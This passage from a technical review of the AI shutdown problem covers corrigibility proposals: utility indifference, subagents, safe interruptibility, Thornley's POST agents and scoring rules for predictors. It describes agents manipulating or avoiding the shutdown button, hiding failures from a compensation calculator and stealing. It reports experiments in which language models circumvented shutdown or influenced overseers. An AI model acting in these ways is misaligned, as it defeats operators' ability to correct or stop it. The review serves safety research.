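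They are least sure that the agent will not manipulate the button. One commenter tried to refute this claim with a lottery that the agent has already entered, where winning brings many paperclips and control of the button. The commenter argued that both subagents would gain by agreeing to leave the button unpressed after a win, because a win is good for one and bad for the other, and the agreement would remove it from the second's forecast. The reply was that this argument uses ordinary conditional forecasts. Under do(), neither subagent believes that it can affect the button, so neither sees a benefit in the plan. The commenter accepted this.

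Another objection is that the second subagent seems bound to veto useful investments. Suppose the default action yields 0 at every step, while another yields −1 now and 10 at every later step. The second subagent is certain that shutdown will come before any of the gains. The reply was that this subagent has its own utility function, which need not count the −1 as a loss. That is fair, but the proposal then depends heavily on the shutdown utility function, which must penalize dangerous child agents and still allow useful investments. It must also rate some useful work above the default, because if the default is to do nothing, the second subagent may veto everything forever.

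The subagents also do not protect the button. The second would not veto its removal, because it expects a press regardless of what happens to the button. The first thinks the button will stay unpressed, so it has no reason to remove it unless the parts are useful. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent would not much care if its work happened to kill its operators. They also assume that the subagents bargain honestly, but a commenter suggested that each might try to destroy the other before the press to eliminate the other's veto.

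### A walk across London

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reprints an account by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and his colleagues worked on the problem. According to MIRI, its workshops produced no really good ideas, and one clever fix amounted to making the agent believe that the button could not be pressed, which would give it a reason to frighten its user after every setback.

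A commenter replied that the narrow problem of switching goals already has a solution, close to Armstrong's indifference with a known adjustment, and gave an example set in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The transmitter then calculates the journey time to each place from where he is and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

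Suppose Bob runs into a closed road and loses 15 minutes. An agent with the 2015 term would have gained by arranging for setbacks to trigger the button, but Bob gains nothing by doing so, because the transmitter accounts for the closed road and compensates him only for what he could still have earned. He behaves as if a press would change nothing, not as if no press could happen. In the project with the device, a press after a failure gives him the −10 he already faced, and the device averages $(90-10)/2=40$.

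MIRI's objection to an agent believing that a press is impossible therefore does not apply to Bob. But MIRI also wants an agent that installs the same button in every robot it builds, and Bob would not meet that requirement. He will not spend even a minute on a route that passes near both landmarks, because the transmitter would compensate him for any loss.

The same weakness affects Holtman's balancing term, which is also computed when the button is pressed. In the discussion of the two-subagent proposal, one of its authors challenged Holtman's design with a choice between two machines. One makes petrol cars forever, while the other switches to electric cars after a press. With Holtman's values, each petrol car made after a press earns −2 plus compensation of $2-(-2)=4$, a total of 2, while each electric car earns 1 plus compensation of $1-1=0$, so the agent prefers the machine that ignores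 the button. A defender of Holtman pointed to a simulation in which the agent chose a production line that it could stop, but the basic balancing term produces that choice only with an addition such as Holtman's penalty of 10,000.

An earlier proposal, from the same discussion in which Soares offered his formula, deals with both the device and the drones. It gives shutdown a fixed weight $p$ whether or not anyone presses the button. After a press, the agent receives $p$ times its shutdown utility plus $1-p$ times the best normal utility it could still have reached, given everything it has observed. Without a press the roles are reversed. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the device is still worth less than nothing to the agent, because compensation after a failed project reflects the failure. The drone equipment is now worth fitting:

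$$\text{fit: } 0.99\cdot 99+0.01\cdot 0=98.01,\qquad \text{leave out: } 0.99\cdot 100-0.01\cdot 1{,}000=89.$$

The fixed weight causes no trouble here because the forecasts no longer depend on what a press would signal. But it does determine how much normal utility the agent must gain before it will sacrifice safety. At 1 per cent, the agent would accept the crash for anything that added more than about 10 to normal utility. A participant worried about an agent that decides it must take over the world to save it, and judges that making its army of subagents correctable is not worth the risk of failure. Raising the weight enough to prevent this might make the agent too timid in small decisions. The participant thought that shutdown utility could instead penalise large failures more heavily, though the hard part would then again be designing that function.

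### The same device under four designs

None of these proposals works out the device example, but their definitions determine its scores. The project again yields 100 or 0 with equal chance, the device subtracts 10, and shutdown is worth 0. Compensation fixed in advance is set at 50 before the agent decides whether to build the device.

| Design | No device | With device: success | With device: failure | With device: average |
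|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation fixed in advance | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Realised value without a press, do() forecast after one | 50 | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| do() forecasts on both branches | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Compensation computed at the press from all the agent knows | 50 | 90 | −10 | 40 |

The agent gains from the device only if the average exceeds 50. In the first two designs, the agent receives the full value when the news is good, but a forecast made without the news when it is bad. The third design uses the uninformed forecast in both cases and the fourth uses the informed value in both, and either change removes the gain. So using a do() forecast in one branch is not enough if the agent still receives the actual value in the other.

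### When the agent knows more than the calculator

The fourth design depends on whoever computes the compensation knowing as much as the agent. Let $v_N$ and $v_S$ be what the agent expects from carrying on and from shutting down, and let $F_N$ and $F_S$ be the calculator's forecasts of the same two things. Without a press the agent expects $v_N$. After one it expects $v_S+F_N-F_S$. The gain from a press is therefore

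$$(F_N-v_N)-(F_S-v_S).$$

The agent has an incentive to get the shutdown button pressed when the calculator overestimates the value of normal work or underestimates the value of shutdown. It has an incentive to prevent a press when the errors go the other way.

The covered coin in *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* is an example of this, because the $50 in the red box doesn't depend on how the coin landed. Pressing the button only on tails gets you $75 on average instead of $50. If the attendant refilled the red box to match the blue one after lifting the cloth, you would have no reason to care about the button. But before seeing the coin, you would pay him up to $25 not to refill the box.

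Bob could profit in the same way from a road closure that is missing from the transmitter's data. Suppose the bridge is really 50 minutes away, the transmitter still estimates 20, and the cathedral is 30 minutes away. If someone presses the button, Bob reaches the cathedral 20 minutes sooner than he could reach the bridge and also collects £10 in compensation, so he is £30 better off. He therefore wants someone to press the button, and has reason to keep quiet about the closure until they do.

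With the project, the agent's gain depends on how likely the calculator is to find out. Suppose that it learns of a failure, and of the device, with probability $r$, and otherwise still pays 50. The device then scores

$$0.5\cdot 90+0.5\,\big(r\cdot(-10)+(1-r)\cdot 50\big)=70-30r,$$

which is above 50 unless the calculator learns the truth at least two thirds of the time. An agent that can hide its failures has a reason to build the device and hide them.

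The agent benefits just as much from a pessimistic forecast about shutdown. The machine in Holtman's factory that would sabotage a hypothetical electric-car maker worked by lowering $F_S$. If the agent's own model calculates the compensation, the gap in knowledge disappears, but the compensation becomes a forecast that counts toward the agent's score, and the agent might raise it by editing the model.

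### Bets on the button

An agent also bets badly when its forecasts leave out why people press the button. Taylor's other objection to her own design is that the agent treats the press as unrelated to anyone's wish to press it, so an outsider with ordinary beliefs can offer it bets that it will accept and lose. A commenter made the same point about Wentworth and Lorell's subagents. Another participant replied by suggesting a third subagent with accurate beliefs. It would care only about winning money from the other two, which would keep the agent's overall betting odds sensible. The participant had no good argument either way about whether this would give the agent a new reason to influence the button.

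*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that some such conflict is unavoidable. It sets out two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action is better than another given a press, and also better given no press, the agent prefers it.

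The first requires the agent to bet sensibly when its bet does not affect the button. The second requires it not to give up utility just to change the chance that the button is pressed. Each sounds reasonable, but no agent can satisfy both in every situation without having circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The proof replaces the button with a war between Northland and Southland, which exactly one side will win. The agent sends a courier to one of the two countries with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also a persuasive pacifist, so the country he visits will probably surrender and has only a 10 per cent chance of winning.

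| Courier goes to | Bet on | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer the second row to the first, because the odds of the war are the same and the expected utility is higher. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third row to the second, because the third yields 0.1 more whoever wins. Sane betting then requires it to prefer the fourth row to the third, and weak indifference requires it to prefer the first to the fourth, so its preferences form a cycle. The proof constructs a similar cycle for any utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes.

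The 2015 agent doesn't bet sensibly on whether the button will be pressed. However likely a press is, the agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the button stays unpressed and destroys a million if someone presses it, because its compensation covers the loss. The bet need not affect the shutdown itself, since it can be sealed in a container that nobody opens until long after the press. An agent that scores normal utility under do(unpressed) also accepts this bet.

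If compensation is instead computed when the button is pressed, the agent has already lost the bet, and the forecast of normal utility includes the million missing paperclips. The agent therefore judges the bet at its real odds, but it also gains an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, because a balancing term like Holtman's cancels only the effect of changing goals and not the other consequences of a press. For example, if Bob's normal earnings included a bet that paid £20 on a press, the term would leave him with the £20, and he would want to press.

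A designer has to decide which condition to relax. A commenter on the proof argues for dropping sane betting, using the example of an AI that raises human intelligence through medicine. The AI can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that works sooner and also makes everyone love the AI. Neither plan carries much risk of shutdown, so an agent that bets sanely picks the virus. The commenter instead proposes a weighted sum of normal utility under do(unpressed) and shutdown utility under do(pressed), much like Taylor's objective. But the virus still works sooner when the button is held unpressed. Only the shutdown term could count against the virus, and only if the designers had written it to account for the virus's effects on people.

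## Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown

Compensation keeps the chance of a button press in the agent's calculation and adds a reward to cancel its effect. Designers can instead make the agent ignore that chance when it compares actions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) proposed a way to do this for agents that learn by trial and error. Thornley has since proposed another for agents that understand their off button and can plan around it.

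### Interruptions that teach the agent nothing

Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half of the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot gets nothing for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, which nobody intended. A more capable learner might disable its shutdown button instead. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, requires that interrupting an agent not teach it to avoid later interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong add that the agent must not learn to seek them either.

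Their first step is to build the interruption into the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent's program temporarily replaces its normal choice of action with an interruption policy, such as stopping or walking back indoors. To the learning algorithm, this looks as if the agent had chosen the action itself. Let $\pi$ be the normal policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the interruption policy, $I$ a signal that is 1 after a press and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ the probability that the agent heeds the signal at time $t$. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

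$$\theta_t I\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+(1-\theta_t I)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The normal policy is safely interruptible if designers can let $\theta_t$ rise to 1 and the policy still eventually chooses as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for any signal and any interruption policy, starting from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

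### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent has this property depends on a small detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the agent acts, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Each algorithm then moves the old estimate towards a target:

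$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later reward. Q-learning values the new state by the best action available there, while Sarsa values it by the action $a'$ that the agent takes next, even if an interruption forces that action.

The following adapts a two-state example from the paper to the warehouse robot. Indoors, the robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 and stay where it is, or carry a box out to the yard for 1. In the yard, it can bring another box in for 1, but if someone interrupts it there, it goes back in empty-handed for 0. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, going back and forth is worth $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, and sorting forever is worth 1.8. Now suppose someone interrupts the robot on half of its visits to the yard. Once learning has settled, the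 estimates are as follows.

| Algorithm | Being in the yard | Going out | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Sarsa | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The Q-learner learns that walking in empty-handed is a poor action, but this doesn't lower its estimate for the yard, because a better action is available there, so it keeps going out. Sarsa averages the two outcomes in the yard, 1.9 for bringing in a box and 0.9 for coming in without one, so the robot stays indoors, where nobody interrupts it. Sarsa's choice is correct, because an agent that counts its interruptions gets more reward by staying in, and the outcome maximiser avoids the button for the same reason.

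With a small correction, Sarsa responds to an interruption by updating its table with an action drawn from the normal policy instead of the forced one. The value of the yard then returns to 2. Yudkowsky describes the general idea as updating the agent as if it had received the reward it expected. As in utility indifference, a forecast replaces the lost reward, but here the agent has no reason to inflate the forecast, because it picks the action with the highest entry in its table and does not plan to raise the entries.

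### Where safe interruptibility stops

The method works only if the learning algorithm receives an interruption as one of the agent's own actions. Suppose instead that when the robot tries to bring in a box, half of the time a person picks the robot up and carries it indoors. Trying to bring in a box is now worth only $0.5+0.5\cdot1.8=1.4$, and Q-learning gives going out a value of 1.7, just as Sarsa did. Groups of agents raise a similar difficulty, because interrupting one agent changes the environment of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to groups and notes that interruptions may change the joint policy the agents learn.

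More capable agents may treat every interruption as part of their environment. In the warehouse, the state includes boxes and positions but not the robot's program or its button. A planner that modeled both the program and the button could predict that going out to fetch a box would sometimes end with its own motors taking it home. It would again count interruptions as a result of going out, and would have reason to avoid them or interfere with the button.

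The model also has no action that deletes the interruption rule, which Orseau and Armstrong treat as part of the agent, so their proofs do not cover an agent that can rewrite itself. Because a Q-learner's estimates already ignore interruptions, it would have no reason either to delete the rule or to keep it.

The agent must also ignore some presses early in training, because it has to try every action many times to learn, and constant interruptions could prevent this. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the chance of ignoring a press on the $n$th visit to a state is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at most one in ten on the hundredth visit.

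Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It plans far better than a Q-learner, but none of the worlds it considers includes the interruption rule, so the example doesn't show what an agent would do if it understood the rule.

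Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the approach works for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of learning a table of values. The approach also does not make an agent prepare for shutdown. If people interrupt a robot at 2 a.m. every night, they would like it to leave its work in good order first, and Orseau and Armstrong suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

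### No preference between a short run and a long one

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, considers agents that know people can shut them down. He proposes training them to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

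A POST version of the fact-finding agent from his earlier theorems picks at random between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with five, and it would still do so if the long one had a thousand. These preferences violate Completeness, the condition that made such ties rare in those theorems.

A trader can exploit some agents with incomplete preferences by offering them a series of swaps that ends with the agent paying for something it could have had free. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

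Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never faces a choice between fixed lengths, so an agent that picks at random between lengths need not resist shutdown half of the time. If it allows shutdown, the order might still fail, and if it resists, its operators might still succeed. Every option therefore gives every length some probability, and the options differ in those probabilities and in what the agent achieves at each length.

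He then compares the agent to a customer in an ice-cream shop who has no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel towards one flavour for a dollar, and the customer refuses because there is no reason to pay for that. In the same way, Thornley argues, an agent with no preference between lengths will not give anything up to make one length more likely. He calls this property Neutrality. Formally, suppose options X and Y give nonzero probability to exactly the same lengths. If X is at least as good as Y at each of those lengths and better at one, the agent always picks X, whatever the probabilities are.

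He illustrates it with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields more paperclips whether the agent runs for the shorter or the longer time. The argument's main attraction is that it holds even if the agent's goal is badly wrong. It requires only that resistance uses up resources the agent could have spent on its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the off button because the site is convenient. He suggests providing several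 ways to switch the agent off, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

Neutrality does not decide between options when each is better at a different length. Suppose one plan earns \$1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and \$3 later. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. If $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected utility of option X given that the trajectory has length $l$, the agent picks X over Y whenever

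$$\sum_{l}u(X\mid l)>\sum_{l}u(Y\mid l).$$

This is expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths removed. The first plan scores $1+1=2$ and the second scores $0+3=3$, so the agent invests. Developers can also train the agent to give some lengths more weight than others, which makes it act as if it had fixed beliefs about when shutdown will come. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money but wouldn't spend any of it on staying alive.

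In the running example, completing the task is worth 100 and disabling the button subtracts 10. Leaving the button alone scores 0 if shutdown comes first and 100 if it does not. Disabling it scores −10 and 90 in the same two cases, so the agent leaves it alone however likely a press is.

### When shutdown carries news

The terms in Neutrality+ are ordinary conditional expectations, so the agent may still gain by managing the news. Take the project that pays 100 or 0 with equal chance, and the device that takes 10 and presses the button if the project fails. Suppose a press comes after the result and doesn't change it, and people rarely press the button for other reasons.

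| Option | If nobody presses | If the button is pressed | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Device | 90 | −10 | 40 | 80 |

Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent builds the device, because the device is better at one trajectory length and worse at the other. Under Neutrality+, the agent builds it if the longer trajectory has more than 60 per cent of the weight. If pressing the button also wipes out the project's result, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Neutrality+ therefore rewards tying shutdown to bad news unless early shutdown has a lot of weight, and giving it that much weight would make the agent less willing to invest for the long term. The design has the same flaw as the agent in Arbital that gives fixed weights to the two states of the button.

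Like the agent with the 2015 compensation term, this one may resist operators who press the button only when the project succeeds, because its score depends on which outcomes they press after, though not on how often they press. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, spending 10 to persuade them to ignore the result raises its score from $0.1\cdot100=10$ to 40.

Thornley discusses a related case. An agent might treat having resisted and survived as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips in that situation. He expects the effect to be weak for several reasons:

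- Surviving without having resisted is good news too, since it suggests that people will let the agent work.
- Surviving after very little resistance is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a lot, so the agent would resist only feebly.
- Evidence about its own power matters less as the agent comes to know how powerful it is.
- People can make resistance more expensive.

These replies apply less well to the device. Luck varies from project to project, and the agent can't learn it in advance. A weak device also does little for the score. One that catches one failure in a hundred raises the forecast for an unpressed button only from 50 to about 50.3. Attaching a penalty to the device would work, but with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the penalty would have to reach 40.

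### Training agents to be neutral

An ordinary reward teaches an agent to pick whichever length pays best. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward that favours random choice. The agent plays the same small world many times and can't remember earlier rounds. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

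where $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its present length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short run earns 1.11. An agent with a memory would alternate. Without one, it does best by choosing each length half of the time and then collecting all it can. Dividing by $m$ stops richer coins from making the long run more attractive.

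The first tests used a single gridworld and a very simple learner. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones, each with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 meant always choosing the same run length and 1 meant an even split between two lengths. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. A constant split of about 79 to 21 would give a similar score.

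The neutral agents also collected 74 per cent of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better in the gridworlds they trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on text versions of the gridworlds. In a further test, models could gain time by influencing a human overseer. A model trained with an ordinary reward did so in 91 per cent of cases, and the model trained for neutrality did so in 47 per cent. The 47 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because a model that had only learned to pick evenly between two options would produce a similar result.

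A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, addresses this problem. It trains two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offers a better and a worse result for each run length, short and long. The main test uses 500 prompts of a new kind, in which the model can give something up to change the odds of shutdown.

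In one example, a model is drafting a mayor's speech. The draft will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and the chance of early shutdown is 60 per cent. The model can cut that chance to 30 per cent, but doing so lowers both scores by 1. An agent that maximises expected score would do this, because its expected score rises from 6.0 to 6.5. A neutral agent would not, because the draft would score one point less whether shutdown came early or late.

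| Model | Chance of choosing the long run | Chance of paying to change shutdown | Prompts on which paying was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 99.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 48.7% | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 78.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |

On the new prompts, both trained models chose to change the odds of shutdown well under half the time, so they had learned more than to answer at random. The Qwen result is more convincing because, in the control tests reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Qwen favoured changing the odds when this also improved its score at each length, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned a general aversion to options that change shutdown.

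Neither model meets the theoretical condition, under which an agent never pays. If they drew their answers at random from these probabilities, they would still pay on a fifth to a third of the prompts. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown and had no real chance to prevent it.

### What indifference to shutdown costs

Hudson objects that a POST agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if survival were certain. Suppose an agent is ordered to stop now, and the order has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. The agent can tidy up, which is worth 10 if it stops now, or carry on, which is worth 1 if it survives. An expected-utility maximiser tidies up. But if the agent gives equal weight to a thousand possible shutdown times, stopping now is only one of them. Tidying up then scores 10 and carrying on scores 999, so the agent carries on as if the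 order will fail.

Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless in this general way. In his example, an agent working for a user can earn \$1 honestly or steal \$2. The chance of early shutdown is 1 per cent if it works honestly and 99 per cent if it steals. If the agent keeps running, it will earn the user another \$100. Honest work brings the user about \$100 on average and theft about \$3, yet the agent steals, because theft brings in more both with early shutdown (\$2 rather than \$1) and without it (\$102 rather than \$101).

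He replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, but this one at least lets them switch it off, after which they can retrain it. If they teach it to dislike theft enough to cancel the \$2, it chooses honest work at either length. Developers would therefore need to get only POST right on the first attempt and could correct the agent's other preferences later.

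That is a reasonable answer for petty theft, but it assumes that people can fix whatever the agent does before they stop it. Hudson's case would also take more retraining, because developers would have to make tidying up worth over 999 instead of 10, or give much more weight to the shutdown time that the operators ordered.

Thornley adds that an agent need not be indifferent to every kind of harm. If shutdown means receiving a particular signal, a neutral robot can still try to avoid being hit by a car, because a crash doesn't change when the signal arrives. Agents that create helpers to resist shutdown are a harder problem. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, he concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do this, but points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing.

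Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST agents lose performance. He compares such an agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept his money. The dodger overlooks that paying his taxes makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent collects all it can in whatever time it has but overlooks that it could have had more time. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4, an ordinary agent always gets 4 and a neutral one averages 3, yet both get the maximum score for usefulness as Cullen and colleagues define it. If the second coin is worth 1,000, the neutral agent averages 501.

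Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues that random choice belongs to training, where lengths are fixed, and that an agent satisfying Neutrality+ in the real world would work and invest much like any other. Nobody has yet tested this. Even if he is right, a neutral agent still loses something wherever more time would be worth a sacrifice, as with the half point it gives up on the mayor's speech.

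Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would resist is thin. He discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening.

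Thornley, however, proposes POST as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed to align an agent and have also failed to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Experiments in which models obey once the instruction is clear provide little evidence about how such agents would behave.

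## Forecasts made by a separate predictor or a human overseer

An agent scored on its own later forecast can raise its score by editing the model that produces the forecast, without improving anything else. Designers might therefore prefer to get the forecast from a separate predictor or a human overseer. A separate predictor needs an incentive to forecast well, and that incentive can lead it to interfere with events. A human overseer may simply want good results, but the agent can try to influence the overseer's opinion.

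### A predictor paid for accuracy

Let $x$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the forecast probability. One common rule pays the predictor $1-(x-p)^2$. If the true chance is $q$, the predictor expects

$$1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2.$$

The last term is what it loses by misreporting, which is zero only when $p=q$. A proper scoring rule is a payment under which no report earns more on average than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rules assumes that forecasts do not affect events. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

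Forecasts often break this assumption by affecting the outcomes they predict. A forecast of inflation, for example, changes what people buy, which changes inflation. Researchers call this performative prediction. It affects the predictor's incentives because the middle term, $q(1-q)$, depends on the event and not on the predictor's honesty. An honest predictor scores 0.75 on an even chance and 1 on a certainty, so it scores higher if it can make the world more predictable.

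Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast $p$ of the chance that a bank will fail, and worried customers make the true chance $0.2+0.5p$. A forecast of 40 per cent is accurate once published, and scores 0.76. A forecast of 0 makes the true chance 20 per cent and scores $1-0.16-0.04=0.80$, so the analyst announces that the bank is certain to survive. For a weaker bank with a true chance of $0.3+0.5p$, the accurate forecast is 60 per cent and again scores 0.76. Announcing certain failure scores 0.80 and raises the chance of failure to 80 per cent.

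Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the predictor's beliefs after publication. They show that the highest-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, they can design scoring rules whose best forecasts are arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, in a model of yes-or-no predictions with audits.

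In some cases no forecast can be accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. The predictor's best forecast is exactly 70 per cent, the highest that does not trigger the extra care. Under the scoring rule above, this forecast scores 0.87, while any forecast that triggers the care scores less than 0.59.

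Training on past data doesn't reward such forecasts directly, because a forecast cannot change what has already happened. Hudson lists several ways a model might come to make them anyway. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Market competition might favour predictors that make events easier to predict. A model trained on history might also generalise badly once people start acting on its forecasts.

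### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

The hospital's forecast affects mortality only through the hospital's response to it. The hospital could therefore ask for two forecasts, one for each possible response, and use them to choose a response. This removes the original problem but gives the predictor a new way to influence the choice.

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. The person in charge, whom economists call the principal, takes the action with the higher forecast chance of success. Only that action's forecast can be scored, because nobody finds out what the other action would have done.

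| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | True chance of success | Predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | B | 0.1 | 0.65 |

The predictor gains by understating A because nobody then takes A, so the false forecast is never scored, and its forecast for B is true. Overstating B would also get B taken, but the principal would then score the false forecast.

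Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. According to Hudson, they showed that if a principal relies on one predictor and takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the principal will always choose the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike and rewards only accuracy. The result matters because designers use such rules when they cannot specify how good each outcome is.

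A predictor of this kind can also cause a shutdown. Suppose people ask how likely an accident is if an agent keeps running and if they switch it off. They will switch it off if the first forecast is above 50 per cent. The true chances are 30 per cent and 0, and an honest predictor scores 0.79 on average. A predictor that answers 60 per cent and 0 gets the agent switched off and scores 1, because it correctly forecast no accident after a shutdown.

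Hudson discusses two earlier remedies that need only one predictor. In one, the predictor chooses the action and is rewarded in proportion to the principal's utility. Designers must then specify that utility, and the predictor becomes an outcome maximiser with the usual reasons to protect itself from shutdown. In the other, the principal chooses partly at random, with some chance of taking any action. If the principal also divides each score by the chance of taking that action, an honest predictor expects a score of $0.76+0.91=1.67$ whichever action the principal favours, so it has no reason to steer the choice. But the principal must risk taking even catastrophic actions, and actions with tiny probabilities provide very little training data.

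### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's own remedy is to have two or more predictors forecast the same things, and to give each one its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the rule above, the first predictor expects

$$(p_2-q)^2-(p_1-q)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their forecasts for the action taken. The $q(1-q)$ term appears in both scores and cancels, so neither predictor gains from a more predictable action. The principal takes the action with the most favourable forecast from either predictor, a rule that Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, calls "optimistic".

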